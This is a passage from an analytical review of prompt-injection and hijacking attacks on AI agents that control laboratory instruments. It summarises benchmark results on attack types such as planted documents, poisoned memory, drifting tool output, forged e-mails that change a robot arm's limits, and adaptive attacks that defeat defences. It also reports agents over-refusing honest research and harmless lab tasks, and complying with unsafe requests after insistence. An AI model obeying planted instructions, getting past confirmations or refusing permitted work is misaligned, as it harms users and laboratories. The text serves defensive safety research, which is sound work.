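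The proposed remedy has three parts. Human regulation would require training and a licence for users, certification for developers, and review by a committee like those that approve clinical studies. Agent alignment would train agents on step-by-step records of how experts work, and reward sound sequences of actions as well as sound answers. Agent regulation and environmental feedback would govern the agent's actions through rehearsal in simulation, critiques of its plans by other models, and human approval before it uses a critical tool.

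Licences would help least against hijacking. The 2024 version would link every session to the user's licence, but a hijacked agent works in the session of a trained and licensed person, who might get the blame. Alignment might help if it taught the agent to distrust orders found in documents, although Tang and colleagues designed it to prevent dangerous requests and dangerous plans. Agent regulation is the most promising because it acts on commands. Tang and colleagues also want evaluators to judge an agent's behaviour in context, since the same action can be safe in one situation and harmful in another. Command D is such an action. Safe-SDL, a later framework for self-driving laboratories, addresses commands that depend on the state of the equipment.

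Tang and colleagues' central claim is that developers must put risk control ahead of autonomous capability. They argue that accidents with pathogens or reactive chemicals can be severe and hard to reverse, and that agents will become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Both points seem right, but they don't establish how much autonomy to give up for how much safety. The paper also says the two must be balanced, which is a weaker position than putting one first.

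The case for autonomy is strongest where each experiment depends on the last. Boiko and colleagues had GPT-4 choose reaction conditions over at most 20 rounds, seeing each result before making the next choice. It found better conditions than a standard optimization method while trying no more than 7 per cent of the possible combinations. The results came from existing datasets, and the team couldn't rule out that GPT-4 had seen the data in training. Still, they illustrate why a researcher would want the loop to run without waiting for a person at each round. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* predicts that agents will make science more productive as they become more reliable, and acknowledges that people will resist a ban on automating particular tasks because it would reduce efficiency. It recommends that laboratories decide which tasks to automate and which to leave to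 people.

Tang and colleagues admit that more thorough checks slow an agent down and may rule out some real-time uses. They propose graduated autonomy, in which an agent starts with well-understood, low-risk tasks and gains freedom as it meets safety targets. This is sensible for accidental errors, since a long record of good work is evidence that an agent seldom makes them, but such a record is weaker evidence about attacks. If an agent has read only clean documents for six months, its record doesn't show how it would react to a hostile one, and by then it may be allowed to run overnight.

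Some safeguards also take away almost none of the agent's autonomy. A hardware limit on the shaker's temperature doesn't slow down any legitimate experiment, and it makes a researcher more willing to leave the agent alone. "Safeguards first" is easy to accept for such limits, but it means giving up real autonomy when the safeguard is a person's approval or a model that refuses doubtful work.

### SafeScientist and the malicious instructor

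In *SafeScientist*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built safeguards of this second sort and attacked them. Several model-driven "experts" in SafeScientist discuss a research question, and the system then searches the literature, uses simulated tools and writes a paper. It has four layers of defence. Two detectors screen the user's request, and the system rejects it if either flags it. Another model monitors the discussion and intervenes when it turns dangerous. A tool monitor checks calls against each instrument's operating rules, and an ethics reviewer examines the finished paper.

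To test the system, the team wrote SciSafetyBench. Its main part has 240 risky research tasks, ten for each combination of six scientific fields and four sources of risk adapted from Tang and colleagues. The four sources are openly malicious requests, requests that disguise a malicious purpose, honest requests with harmful side effects, and tasks that are inherently dangerous. The other part has 120 tasks involving 30 laboratory tools. Each tool is a text function, not a real instrument, with settings such as temperature, and the dataset lists hazardous values and combinations of values.

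Zhu and colleagues report that SafeScientist improved safety by about 35 per cent over earlier systems. This figure compares a version without the request screen, which GPT-4o rated 3.30 out of 5 for safety, with two earlier research agents, which both got 2.45. When one of the two detectors screened requests, the rating rose to 4.83, but that version rejected 18 of the 20 tasks. Every rejection automatically counted as a 5, so a system that refused everything would have had a perfect score. The two accepted tasks must have averaged about 3.3, the same as without the screen.

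The 18 refusals almost certainly included some honest research, which the rating does not reflect. The 20 tasks were chosen at random from the benchmark's biology tasks, and in half of those biology tasks the user has no harmful purpose. Zhu and colleagues say that quality did not suffer, but they could judge the screened version's quality only on the two tasks it accepted.

In another test, the team disguised the risky requests in seven ways. Averaged over the plain and disguised versions, the two detectors together rejected 78.7 per cent, compared with 30.1 per cent for GPT-4o alone. Zhu and colleagues call these attacks prompt injections, but they are jailbreaks because the user writes them. This screening happens before the research begins, so it would miss hostile text that arrives later with the search results.

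Two further tests were closer to the case of an agent being deceived. In the first, a malicious agent disguised as an expert joined the discussion and tried to steer it toward dangerous ideas. Safety ratings barely changed in five of the six fields. In chemistry they fell from 2.80 to 2.25, and the defending agent raised them only to 2.28. In the second, the attacker spoke directly to the agent that writes up the final idea, and ratings fell to 0.5 in every field. When a defender also spoke to that agent, ratings rose to between 3.66 and 4.22, higher than with no attacker or defender.

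Zhu and colleagues suggest that a late confrontation between attacker and defender provokes deeper reasoning about safety. A simpler explanation may be that the agent that writes the summary largely follows whoever speaks to it directly, and a defender told to promote safety raises the rating with or without an attacker. If so, a laboratory should worry most about text that reaches an agent just before it commits to a plan. The numbers are weak evidence, though, because the preprint's caption describes them as placeholders and gives a scale of 1 to 5, on which 0.5 is impossible.

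In the other test, which is the most relevant to instruments, a malicious experiment instructor tried to trick the agent into using the simulated tools dangerously, and a program checked each tool call against the safety rules.

| Instructions | Tool monitor | Calls that followed the safety rules | Tasks that human reviewers judged safe and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Off | 43.3% | 70.6% |
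| Malicious | Off | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Benign | On | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Malicious | On | 47.5% | 60.0% |

Without the monitor, the agent almost completely gave in to the malicious instructor. The monitor restored most of the lost safety by examining tool calls, so it didn't have to recognize the instructor as an attacker. But even with the monitor on and nobody attacking, the agent was safe only about half the time. In this test, GPT-4o's ordinary mistakes were a bigger problem than the instructor once the monitor was on. The two measures were also inconsistent, because reviewers approved more work as both safe and correct than the program found safe. The reviewers' random sample of ten tasks per field may have been easier, or the program may have been stricter than the reviewers.

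Zhu and colleagues describe the instructor as deceiving the agent, yet they label the same condition "malicious user" in their results. The agent has reason to obey an instructor, who can state the dangerous order openly. But it may ignore a sentence hidden in a log and follow an honest user's instructions instead. The fall from 43.3 to 5.8 per cent therefore can't be used to estimate how often planted text would succeed.

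### Knowing a hazard and acting on it

A model that understood laboratory hazards might refuse a harmful command even if it failed to notice that the command came from an attacker. Two benchmarks measure that understanding. Both focus on the model's own mistakes and include no attacker, although one also tests whether models refuse unsafe tasks.

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written laboratory scenarios. GPT-4o answered 86.55 per cent of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly. No model exceeded 70 per cent on the scenarios when it had to list the dangers itself. When the question named an unsafe action and asked what would follow, the best score was 85.85 per cent. Models were therefore much better at explaining a danger they had been shown than at finding one themselves.

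On average, the models identified 70.31 per cent of the most common hazards but only 52.91 per cent of the problems that arise from improper operation, the category closest to a bad instrument command. In one scenario, students heated flammable solvents in open containers. GPT-4o repeatedly mentioned the risk of fire but left out burns and the effects of breathing the vapour. Zhou and colleagues found that models often focused on the most dramatic hazard and neglected the rest.

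The small GPT-4o-mini came first in hazard identification, at 67.85 per cent, because it listed more hazards and so matched more of the expected answers. When Zhou and colleagues fixed the number of hazards, the larger GPT-4o beat it. All of these models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

Giving the models more information did not close the gap. Access to the ChemCrow tools did not significantly improve GPT-4o's performance and slightly lowered its multiple-choice score. Using a plain retrieval system to add relevant safety documents to the prompt often made answers worse, even for the strongest models. Zhou and colleagues think that accurate but general text distracted the models from the details of the situation. If so, a document written to distract the models should also worsen their answers, though the researchers did not test one.

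In *LABSHIELD* (March 2026), Sun, Chi and colleagues asked models questions closer to a robot's work. They recorded scenes at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink through cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists, and built 164 tasks from them. The tasks range from harmless ones the robot may carry out, to ones where it should stop and alert someone, to ones it must refuse. More than 30 models answered multiple-choice questions about the scenes, then had to identify the unsafe factors, explain the hazard and write a plan in their own words.

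People with relevant training scored 92.0 on the multiple-choice questions and 87.3 on the combined safety score for the open answers. The models in the main results scored on average 32 points lower on the open answers than on multiple choice. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the best safety score among them, 53.7, against 76.4 on multiple choice. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both scored 73.2 on multiple choice but had safety scores of 41.7 and 51.2, so a laboratory could not have chosen between them using the easier test. In moderate- and high-risk scenes, GPT-5.2 underestimated the danger 32.9 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent for people.

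Sun and colleagues trace much of the failure to perception. The models focused on opaque, high-contrast objects and often missed transparent glassware. Models that found more of the unsafe factors also handled the high-risk scenes better. Removing the explicit safety rules from the prompt made safety performance much worse, so some of the safe behaviour depended on text in the prompt, where an injected instruction could contradict it.

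These results do show a gap between knowing and acting, but "acting" here means writing a plan, and no robot carried the plans out. GPT-4o also helped to grade the answers, and it graded generously. It gave its own plans 78.4 for feasibility, though only 32.9 per cent of them matched what the experts had written. Some of that difference may reflect reasonable plans that the experts hadn't thought of, but for people the two figures were close, at 88.4 and 85.4. Stronger models have come out since and may be closer to human performance.

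Both benchmarks base their hazards largely on American workplace-safety rules, which protect people, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can resist hijacking that harms only the samples. A model that applied every rule should refuse to send a robot arm toward a moving shaker. The rules would give it no reason to refuse a setting of 65 °C, which ruins the samples but is safe for everyone in the room.

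### An honest user and a deceived agent

Zhu and colleagues cite experiments on hijacking general-purpose agents through data, in which an attacker puts instructions into a tool's reply or an agent's memory. Their own attacks all addressed the agent directly, through disguised requests from the user, a hostile participant in the discussion or a hostile instructor. They did not test what happens when a harmless request leads the agent to a hostile document. Their comparison of six research-agent systems suggests that most were poorly protected at the time. Only SafeScientist defended the discussion and the use of tools, though two of the others screened the user's input.

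Refusal scores are a poor substitute for a test of hijacking, because a model that refused routine commands, such as incubating a plate of protein, would be useless. To measure hijacking, an experimenter has to give the agent a legitimate task, plant an instruction in something it will read, and compare the commands it sends with those it sends when the same material has no planted instruction. Without that comparison, the experimenter couldn't tell a successful injection from an ordinary mistake when the agent is as unreliable as the one in the tool test.

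ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench and a 2025 study of ChemCrow tried attacks of this general kind on chemistry agents. But most measurements of planted instructions come from agents that handle e-mail, files and web pages.

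## How often do injected instructions succeed in tests?

Published success rates for injected instructions range from 0 to 100 per cent. Some of the highest come from simulated robots and some of the lowest from agents doing research at a computer, with simulated chemistry agents in between. The studies use different definitions of a successful attack, and none tested an agent that runs instruments in a working laboratory.

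### Planted recipes in 2025

In February 2025, Li, Zhou and colleagues showed in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* that a planted document could mislead science agents. They built a database of more than 10,000 documents containing chemical recipes and added one with a false description of the best way to make a well-known chemical. They asked PaperQA, an agent that answers questions from scientific papers, how best to make the chemical. PaperQA retrieved the false document in all 100 trials, although other documents gave standard recipes for the same chemical. In a related demonstration, when asked for an ordinary pharmaceutical compound, ChemCrow returned a procedure for a highly dangerous substance.

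The 100 out of 100 result is less impressive than it sounds because the question was about the best recipe and the false document was described in its own text as the best, so software that matches questions to documents would naturally rank it high. Li and colleagues give no number of trials for ChemCrow. In some of their ChemCrow tests, the hazardous request also went directly to the agent, as in a jailbreak by a user, so it is hard to tell how much the planted document contributed. Planting a recipe that misstates its product is also data poisoning as much as hijacking. Both agents produced only text. Still, after this demonstration it was hard to argue that a science agent is safe as long as its user is honest.

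The same paper's tests on web agents suggest that agents trust some sources much more than others. Anthropic's Computer Use, an agent that operates a browser, gave stored card details to a fake shop in 10 of 10 trials when it arrived there from a post on the forum Reddit, but in 0 of 10 when the researchers gave it the shop's address directly. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent's trust in established platforms. If they are right, science agents may also be more likely to obey text planted on preprint servers and in well-known data repositories. However, the Reddit trials began with the agent already reading the post, so they don't measure how often it would have found the post by itself. Most of the rates in later studies have the same limitation.

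### Simulated chemistry agents

*ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (Yao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements for science agents. The test agent could search the literature, propose structures, predict properties and assess syntheses, using four simulated tools. The fullest version also kept a memory between tasks. The attacker, also a language model, tried to make the agent release a complete procedure for preparing a substance in a chosen hazard class.

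Another model graded the agent's final answer. An attack counted as a failure if the agent refused, only named a hazardous target or gave only part of a route. Nobody checked whether the complete procedures would work, so some attacks counted as successes may have produced unusable ones.

The 432 cases combine eight hazard classes, three research settings and 18 pairings of an attack with a version of the agent that could receive it. Each of four models was tested on every case, giving 1,728 runs. The models released a complete hazardous procedure in 442 runs, or 25.6 per cent.

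| Attack | Where the attacker's text entered | Successes | Rate | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | One user message | 111 of 384 | 28.9% | 5.2–42.7% |
| Gradual redirection | Later user messages | 70 of 384 | 18.2% | 10.4–28.1% |
| Tool chaining | User messages that steer successive tool calls | 62 of 192 | 32.3% | 10.4–50.0% |
| Drifting observations | Tool results that slowly shift the agent's goal | 84 of 288 | 29.2% | 8.3–45.8% |
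| Instructions in tool output | A competing order in a document or tool result | 81 of 384 | 21.1% | 3.1–33.3% |
| Poisoned memory | A stored note that the agent reads in a later task | 34 of 96 | 35.4% | 20.8–54.2% |

In the last three attacks, the user is honest and an outside attacker writes only in material the agent reads. Together, these attacks succeeded in 25.9 per cent of runs, about as often as the three attacks by a malicious user (25.3 per cent).

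One explanation is that the result depended mainly on whether the model would write a dangerous procedure, regardless of who asked. If so, these rates may underestimate how often an injected command that could damage a protein sample would succeed. A model trained to refuse dangerous chemistry may stop once the hazardous target becomes clear, but that training gives it no reason to refuse a setting of 65 °C.

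However, the rates may be too high for a document planted once and left alone. In the test, the attacker saw the agent's latest response and a summary of its progress before writing the next piece of text. Somebody who hides a sentence in a preprint can't do that. We can't reliably tell from these data which effect is larger.

The drift attack succeeded more often than open instructions. It filled tool results with what looked like evidence, and each piece made the hazardous goal seem a little more consistent with the research. A model that has learned to distrust orders in tool output may still accept such evidence. If so, defences that check only for commands would miss the more effective attack. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because Yao and colleagues ran the drift attack only on agents with at least two tools and the memory attack only on the fullest version. Some of the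 difference could come from the extra tools.

Success rates varied more between models than between attacks. DeepSeek-V3.2 released a complete procedure in 36.8 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 35.9, compared with 21.1 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and 8.6 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini followed instructions in tool output in only 3 of 96 runs, but poisoned memory worked on it in 8 of 24. The second sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. A laboratory that picked Gemini for its overall score and then let it keep notes between projects would be less protected than that score suggests.

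The success rate varied more with the model under attack than with the attacker. When Yao and colleagues used four models in turn as the attacker, the average success rate ranged from 18.4 to 26.5 per cent across attackers and from 9.8 to 35.0 per cent across the models under attack.

The researchers also tried the cases on five interfaces of existing open-source agents, as far as each interface allowed. SKY, which writes recipes for materials, released complete hazardous procedures in 45.4 per cent of 240 cases. CACTUS, which answers short chemistry questions, released none in 24 cases, but it also completed only 1 of 24 matching harmless tasks, so its result reflects inability more than resistance. SKY refused 51 of the hazardous tasks and only one of the harmless ones, which is better evidence that it recognized some of the hazards. These tests provide little evidence about hijacking through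 documents, because the researchers did not plant text in any of the five interfaces' tool results.

### What the defences left

Yao and colleagues tested six defences on the simulated agent, each against the attacks it could in principle detect.

| Defence | Attacks included | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text as data (spotlighting) | Drift, tool output, memory | 25.9% | 22.5% |
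| Repeating the user's task at every turn | Drift, tool output, memory | 25.9% | 20.4% |
| Injection detector | Drift, tool output, memory | 25.9% | 19.1% |
| Filtering tools by relevance to the task | Drift, tool output | 24.6% | 15.0% |
| Check on candidate substances | All six | 25.6% | 11.0% |
| Registry of known hazards | All six | 25.6% | 9.2% |

The three defences designed to help the model handle untrusted text prevented between 13 and 26 per cent of the successful attacks. The two chemical checks prevented 57 and 64 per cent. These checks do not need to detect an attack, because they examine only what the agent is about to choose or release.

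This supports checks placed near the harmful outcome, but the test favoured them because every target was an established hazard, which is what a registry of known hazards contains. The registry also worked much better for GPT-5.1, where it cut successful attacks from 155 to 24, than for DeepSeek, where it cut them from 159 to 100, and it isn't clear why. The comparison doesn't measure how much harmless work each defence would block.

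Neither chemical check would stop any of the four shaker commands, and ChemCrow's list check would not either. The equivalent for laboratory instruments would be a check on settings and device states, which Yao and colleagues did not test.

### Research tasks at a computer

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report much lower rates in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, which tested agents in 14 simulated domains, including research. In 1,998 of its tasks, an honest user makes an ordinary request while a third party plants instructions in a tool description, in the data the agent reads, or in a skill (a stored set of instructions for a particular job). A program then checks the simulated service to see whether the harm occurred, for example whether a payment went through, which is more reliable than asking a model to grade the answer.

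On the research tasks, planted instructions succeeded between 0.0 and 17.3 per cent of the time, depending on the agent. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.5, had the lowest rate. Across all 14 domains, the rates for the same agents ranged from 17.7 to 55.7 per cent. All but one of the eight agents completed at least 94 per cent of the harmless research tasks, so inability to do such tasks doesn't explain the low rates for planted instructions in research.

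The tests used attacks that had already worked against a stand-in agent running GPT-5.1. An automated attacker had up to ten attempts at each goal, and people then chose good examples from the attacks that succeeded. The percentages therefore measure how often an attack that worked on the stand-in also works on a different agent. An arbitrary sentence in an arbitrary paper would presumably succeed less often, while an attacker who could practise on the actual agent might succeed more often.

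When the user was the attacker, the attack success rate on the research tasks rose to between 19.7 and 63.2 per cent, higher than the injection rate for every agent. Yao and colleagues found no such gap. The two studies used different models, tasks and attackers, so neither shows that agents in general resist malicious instructions in documents better than those from users.

Overall, GPT-5.2 followed 46.7 per cent of planted instructions when it ran in OpenAI's own agent software and 35.6 per cent in another program, OpenClaw, so the success rate depends on the software as well as the model. It also depends on where the text is planted. Attacks on Google's agent, running Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded 63.4 per cent of the time through tool descriptions but only 26.7 per cent through data. For Claude Code, the figures were 31.4 and 19.7 per cent. None of the services that Chen and colleagues name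 is a laboratory instrument, but if the pattern carries over to laboratories, a malicious driver description is more dangerous than a malicious comment in a log, though also harder for a stranger to plant.

### A coding agent with a robot arm

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, November 2026) reports the test closest to a hijacked machine. Its benchmark, ArmedAgent, has 36 tasks in five scenarios, one of them a laboratory. A coding agent sees the scene through a camera and writes programs that move a robot arm, and it can also read files and e-mail. Sun and Zhang tested three OpenAI models in Codex, the company's coding agent, and ran one of them, GPT-6 Astra, at three levels of reasoning effort.

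The tasks cover honest requests that are dangerous in the circumstances, requests from malicious users, and injection. In the injection cases, the user asks for something harmless, but to do it the agent has to read an e-mail, a forged vendor update or driver output that contains the attacker's text. Injection succeeded in 81.82 or 90.91 per cent of cases, depending on the model and effort.

Those percentages correspond to 9 and 10 successes out of 11. The 11 is inferred from the percentages, but it fits the other two categories, whose percentages imply 17 and 8 cases, since the three numbers add up to 36. (For three of the five settings, one malicious-use case seems to be missing.) Each case apparently ran once in each setting, so the difference between 82 and 91 per cent is a single case. Sun and Zhang wrote each of the 11 by hand, so they are not a random sample of possible injections.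 Even if they were, nine successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48 to 98 per cent.

Some attacks also counted as successful without any movement. In one case, an e-mail gives a false, lower rotation limit for one of the arm's joints, and the agent changes the limit in the configuration file from 320 to 40 degrees. Sun and Zhang count an attack of this type as successful once the agent has saved the change, which is reasonable because the new limit applies to every later run. Command C in the shaker case also has the agent change a stored limit, but raising the shaker's limit would remove a protection, whereas lowering the arm's limit makes the arm less useful. The test shows that these agents will change a limit in response to a message if they have permission to edit the file.

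In another case, the agent uses a robot arm to operate a computer. A window offering to install malicious software is open on the screen, and an e-mail asks the agent to press Enter. The arm presses the physical key, which bypasses the confirmation that the agent's software would otherwise have required from the user. The same problem could arise with laboratory instruments, many of which have a touchscreen or start button within reach of a robot arm.

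No agent refused any task, so the unsuccessful runs do not show much resistance. Sun and Zhang classified every run as a success, a refusal, or a failed attempt by an agent that had not noticed the risk. They had no category for an agent that quietly ignores the planted instruction and finishes its user's task, which would be the best outcome in an injection test.

The team also ran five tasks on a real arm, once each, and the harmful outcome occurred in all five. Two were honest requests that led the arm to put water or a wet tissue on exposed electronics, and three asked for offensive drawings. These trials show that an agent's bad decision can do damage through a real arm, but none of them tested an injection. All the evidence that planted text can cause such a decision comes from the simulator.

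### Several robots under one model

In a laboratory, one model may control several devices. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, tested injection in such a system, using simulated kitchen robots. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, chose every robot's actions. The researchers inserted the attacker's text directly, either with the task or among one robot's observations, where the words on a printed notice would appear if a camera read them. They treat their success rates as an upper bound because a real camera might misread the text.

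Attack success here means the share of the attacker's planned actions that the robots completed. In the tests with one robot, the robot completed 20 per cent of the planned actions when a bare order appeared among the observations, and 50 per cent when the same order appeared in the task. The text's source evidently had some effect on the model's response. With three of the four more elaborate wordings, the difference was 10 percentage points or less.

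Longer plans were harder to inject. Attacks through the observations completed an average of 63 per cent of a two-action plan but only 15 per cent of one with four dependent steps. This difficulty does little to protect the laboratory with the shaker, because commands A, B and C each need only one changed value, and D needs only one order to the arm at the wrong moment.

In 10 of 80 single-robot runs, the robot completed both the user's task and the attacker's plan. With two or three robots, this happened in 13 of 30 runs. A supervisor who checked only whether the assigned work was finished would have missed the attack in these runs. Some attacks also caused irreversible damage. In 19 of 20 runs where the target was a mug that the robot had to put away, the robot broke the mug first, then often went back to work on the remaining objects. A laboratory agent would do similar damage if it overheated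 a plate of samples before carrying it carefully to the plate reader.

In tests with two robots, text planted in the first robot's observations led the second to carry out harmful actions in all five runs, although the second robot's own observations contained no planted text. Text planted in the second robot's observations never affected the first. In tests with three robots, text given to the first reached each of the other two in 60 per cent of runs, and text given to the last reached neither.

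Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the order of the prompt, arguing that the model had already chosen the first robot's action before it read the text given to the second. But by their own description, a single request contains every robot's observations and the model then writes all the actions, so it should have read everything before choosing any action. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, that the model tends to give any extra job to a robot later in the list. When both robots received the text, the second performed an average of 7.2 harmful actions and the first 2.4.

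A comment planted in the shaker's log could lead a model to give the arm a command if the same prompt covers both devices. Making a separate request to the model for each robot reduced the attacker's success but did not end it. The robots still shared a memory and a list of subtasks. Each injection condition had only five runs, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

### Laboratory scenes without an attacker

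The most realistic laboratory scenes in this group of studies are in *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), and they do not involve injection. *SayDo* tested six models on 11 tasks, six of them set in a laboratory, in which something in the scene makes an ordinary instruction dangerous. In one, the instruction is to put anything that needs to stay cold into the fridge, but the sample records show that one item is a bacterial culture that does not belong there. Each task has six versions, ranging from a written question about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm.

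In the laboratory tasks, the models chose the unsafe action 14 per cent of the time in chat and 42 per cent of the time when they controlled the arm. Across the benchmark, the three models with openly available weights account for the whole increase. In 73 per cent of all unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before it acted. Earlier laboratory benchmarks could measure this gap between recognising a hazard and avoiding it only in written plans. A chemistry agent's good record in text is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave when it operates an instrument.

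Alt's results conflict with those of Sun and Zhang. In SayDo, GPT-6 Astra acted unsafely in at most 10 per cent of episodes and often declined. In ArmedAgent, the same model never declined, and honest but dangerous requests led to harm in 71 to 94 per cent of cases. The hazards were different, which may explain part of the gap. The software may also contribute, since Codex writes whole programs for the arm, while SayDo's models issue one command at a time and have a command for speaking to the operator. Neither study ran the other's tasks, so it's impossible to say which difference matters, and neither rate can yet be treated as a property of the model.

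The caution that Alt observed also kept the models from finishing many harmless laboratory tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol left 32 per cent of them unfinished and GPT-6 Astra left 41 per cent, often because they stopped to ask how to dispose of a harmless liquid.

SayDo also tested what happens when an operator insists after a refusal. The operator's replies offered reassurance but no new information about the hazard, yet models that had first refused complied in 22 per cent of cases when they controlled a robot, compared with 10 per cent in chat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original dangerous instruction in only 2 of 220 robot episodes but complied after the operator insisted in 54 more. The two GPT models never reversed a refusal. These tests did not involve injection, because the operator was genuine. But Ye and colleagues found that models can mistake text in tool output for the user's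 words, so an attacker might supply the same reassurance in a document. SayDo did not test this because it excludes adversarial inputs.

### What the tests leave out

| Study | Tests injection? | What the attack had to produce | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes, mixed with direct requests and false data | Retrieval of a false document, or a dangerous procedure | None |
| Yao and colleagues | Yes, in three of six attacks | A complete hazardous procedure in text | None, simulated research tools |
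| Chen and colleagues | Yes | A harmful change in a simulated service | None |
| Sun and Zhang | Yes, in about 11 of 36 cases | An unsafe state or a saved configuration change | Simulated arm. The real arm had no injection trials |
| Nagaraja and colleagues | Yes | Harmful actions by kitchen robots | Simulated robots |
| Alt | No | No attack. Measures unsafe obedience to honest requests | Simulated arm, partly in laboratory scenes |

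The chemistry tests cover only text output. A complete hazardous procedure is serious if a person or another program carries it out, but the text has no physical effect by itself. The robot tests include movement, but not the conditions of a working laboratory, where an instrument has its own safety limits, a run may last all night, and the agent may read dozens of papers before it sends a command.

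None of these studies injected an instruction like command B, which asks for a permitted setting that is wrong for the experiment. Most of the attacks aim at an obvious harm, such as a toxic product, a stolen file or a broken object, where refusal training and hazard lists can help. The success rate for a temperature change could be higher than any of the chemistry figures because the command looks routine, or lower because a model with a clear protocol may keep to 37 °C. An experimenter could measure this rate with a heated shaker, a plate of water and a few hundred runs.

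A laboratory cannot calculate its risk by multiplying the published rates, because they all assume that the attacker's text has reached the agent. How often that happens depends on who wants to harm the laboratory and on what the agent reads, and no benchmark measures either factor.

### Has it happened in a real laboratory?

There is no publicly known case of planted text hijacking an agent running equipment in a real laboratory. The attacks on ChemCrow and PaperQA were researchers' demonstrations. The closest documented events happened outside laboratories. Reviewers' models followed instructions hidden in conference papers, and Chen and colleagues refer to a growing number of incidents in which attackers made general-purpose agents leak keys, delete data or start unauthorized transactions.

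The lack of cases is only slightly reassuring. Probably few laboratories yet let one agent both read freely from the web and control instruments without supervision, so attackers have had few opportunities, and most would have little to gain.

A successful attack might also go unrecognized. After command B, the log would look normal and the researcher would have a failed experiment, which is common in any laboratory. An investigator might look for a software bug, as Claude did at Genentech. To tell an attack from a mistake, the investigator would need a record of every command the agent sent and everything it had read, including notes it had saved weeks earlier.

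## Can an agent be made to ignore instructions hidden in data?

Present evidence suggests that agents can only partly be made to ignore instructions hidden in data. Most defences try to help the model recognize or resist planted instructions. These work well against attack texts that researchers wrote in advance, but badly against an attacker who revises the text until it works. A smaller group of designs restricts what planted text can change, on the assumption that it will sometimes fool the model. These designs stop far more attacks, but agents finish fewer tasks under them. They are also hard to apply to experiments, because an instrument reading should change what the agent does next.

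### Ways to help the model resist

Suppose the heated shaker's manual contains a hidden order to incubate at 65 °C, while the researcher has asked for 37 °C.

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, so that the user's request outweighs anything in a tool result. Researchers call this ranking an instruction hierarchy. A related method, used for Meta SecAlign, trains the model on examples that contain injected instructions, so that it learns to keep to the user's task.

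Spotlighting uses a program to put markers around the manual's text, or encode it, before the model receives it. This shows where the text came from and requires no change to the model. Prompt sandwiching repeats the request for 37 °C after the manual. Both methods still depend on the model following the request rather than the hidden order.

An injection detector is a separate, usually small model that reads the manual before the agent does and withholds it if it appears to contain an attack. A variant called DataFilter tries to remove the suspicious sentences and pass on the rest.

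With tool filtering, software works out which tools the user's request needs and gives the agent only those. For an incubation, the agent would get the functions for heating, shaking and moving plates, but not the one that edits stored limits. That rules out command C, but the order for 65 °C could still succeed because the agent needs the heater. Progent, a stricter system, also lets people write rules about the values a tool may receive.

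Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* against directly comparing the results of these defences, because the defences act at different layers. Detection, marking the text and repeating the task each helped only modestly on the simulated chemistry agents.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Developers usually test a defence against a fixed collection of attack texts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences, some against jailbreaks and some against injections, with attackers who could adjust their attacks. In one method, a language model proposes variations of an attack, a program scores them, and the best go into the next round. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

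In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker much less information. They gave it only the number of times each text had succeeded, not which defence the agent used. A language model then had six rounds to improve the text.

| Defence | Study | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Nasr and colleagues | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
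| Repeating the task | Nasr and colleagues | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign (training) | Nasr and colleagues | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard (detector) | Ma and colleagues, on GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI (detector) | Ma and colleagues, on GPT-4o-mini | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (removes text) | Ma and colleagues, on GPT-4o-mini | 12.6% | 33.4% |

The stronger attackers did even better against detectors, succeeding 71 per cent of the time against PIGuard and more than 90 per cent against three others. Nasr and colleagues note that many of the successful texts did not look harmful, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless material. Repeating the user's task fails for a similar reason. An injected order need not contradict the task, so emphasizing the task doesn't exclude the order.

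These rates show that someone can break the defences, but they don't measure how often a planted sentence would succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a large computing budget who, when attacking the detectors, saw a confidence score after every attempt. Even the weaker attacker in *AutoDojo* could count successes, as a thief can count payments that arrive. A person who spoils samples in a distant laboratory usually gets no such signal, but could rehearse on their own copy of the agent if they knew roughly how the laboratory had set it up. Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors may still be worth having against careless or copied attacks.

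However, PIGuard and Protect AI also removed text the agent needed. Even without an attack, this reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model in *AutoDojo*.

The risk also depends on how much the user's request leaves open. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks on this basis. In laboratory terms, "incubate at 37 °C for 30 minutes" specifies everything, "incubate at the temperature in the manual" leaves a value open, and "follow the protocol in this paper" leaves the action itself open. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3 per cent of fully specified cases and 54.2 per cent of cases where the action was open. When the user has told the agent to do whatever a document says, an attacker's step can look like part of the document's ordinary content. This is a problem for laboratories because much of a science agent's appeal is that it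 can carry out a method from a paper.

### Do newer models resist better?

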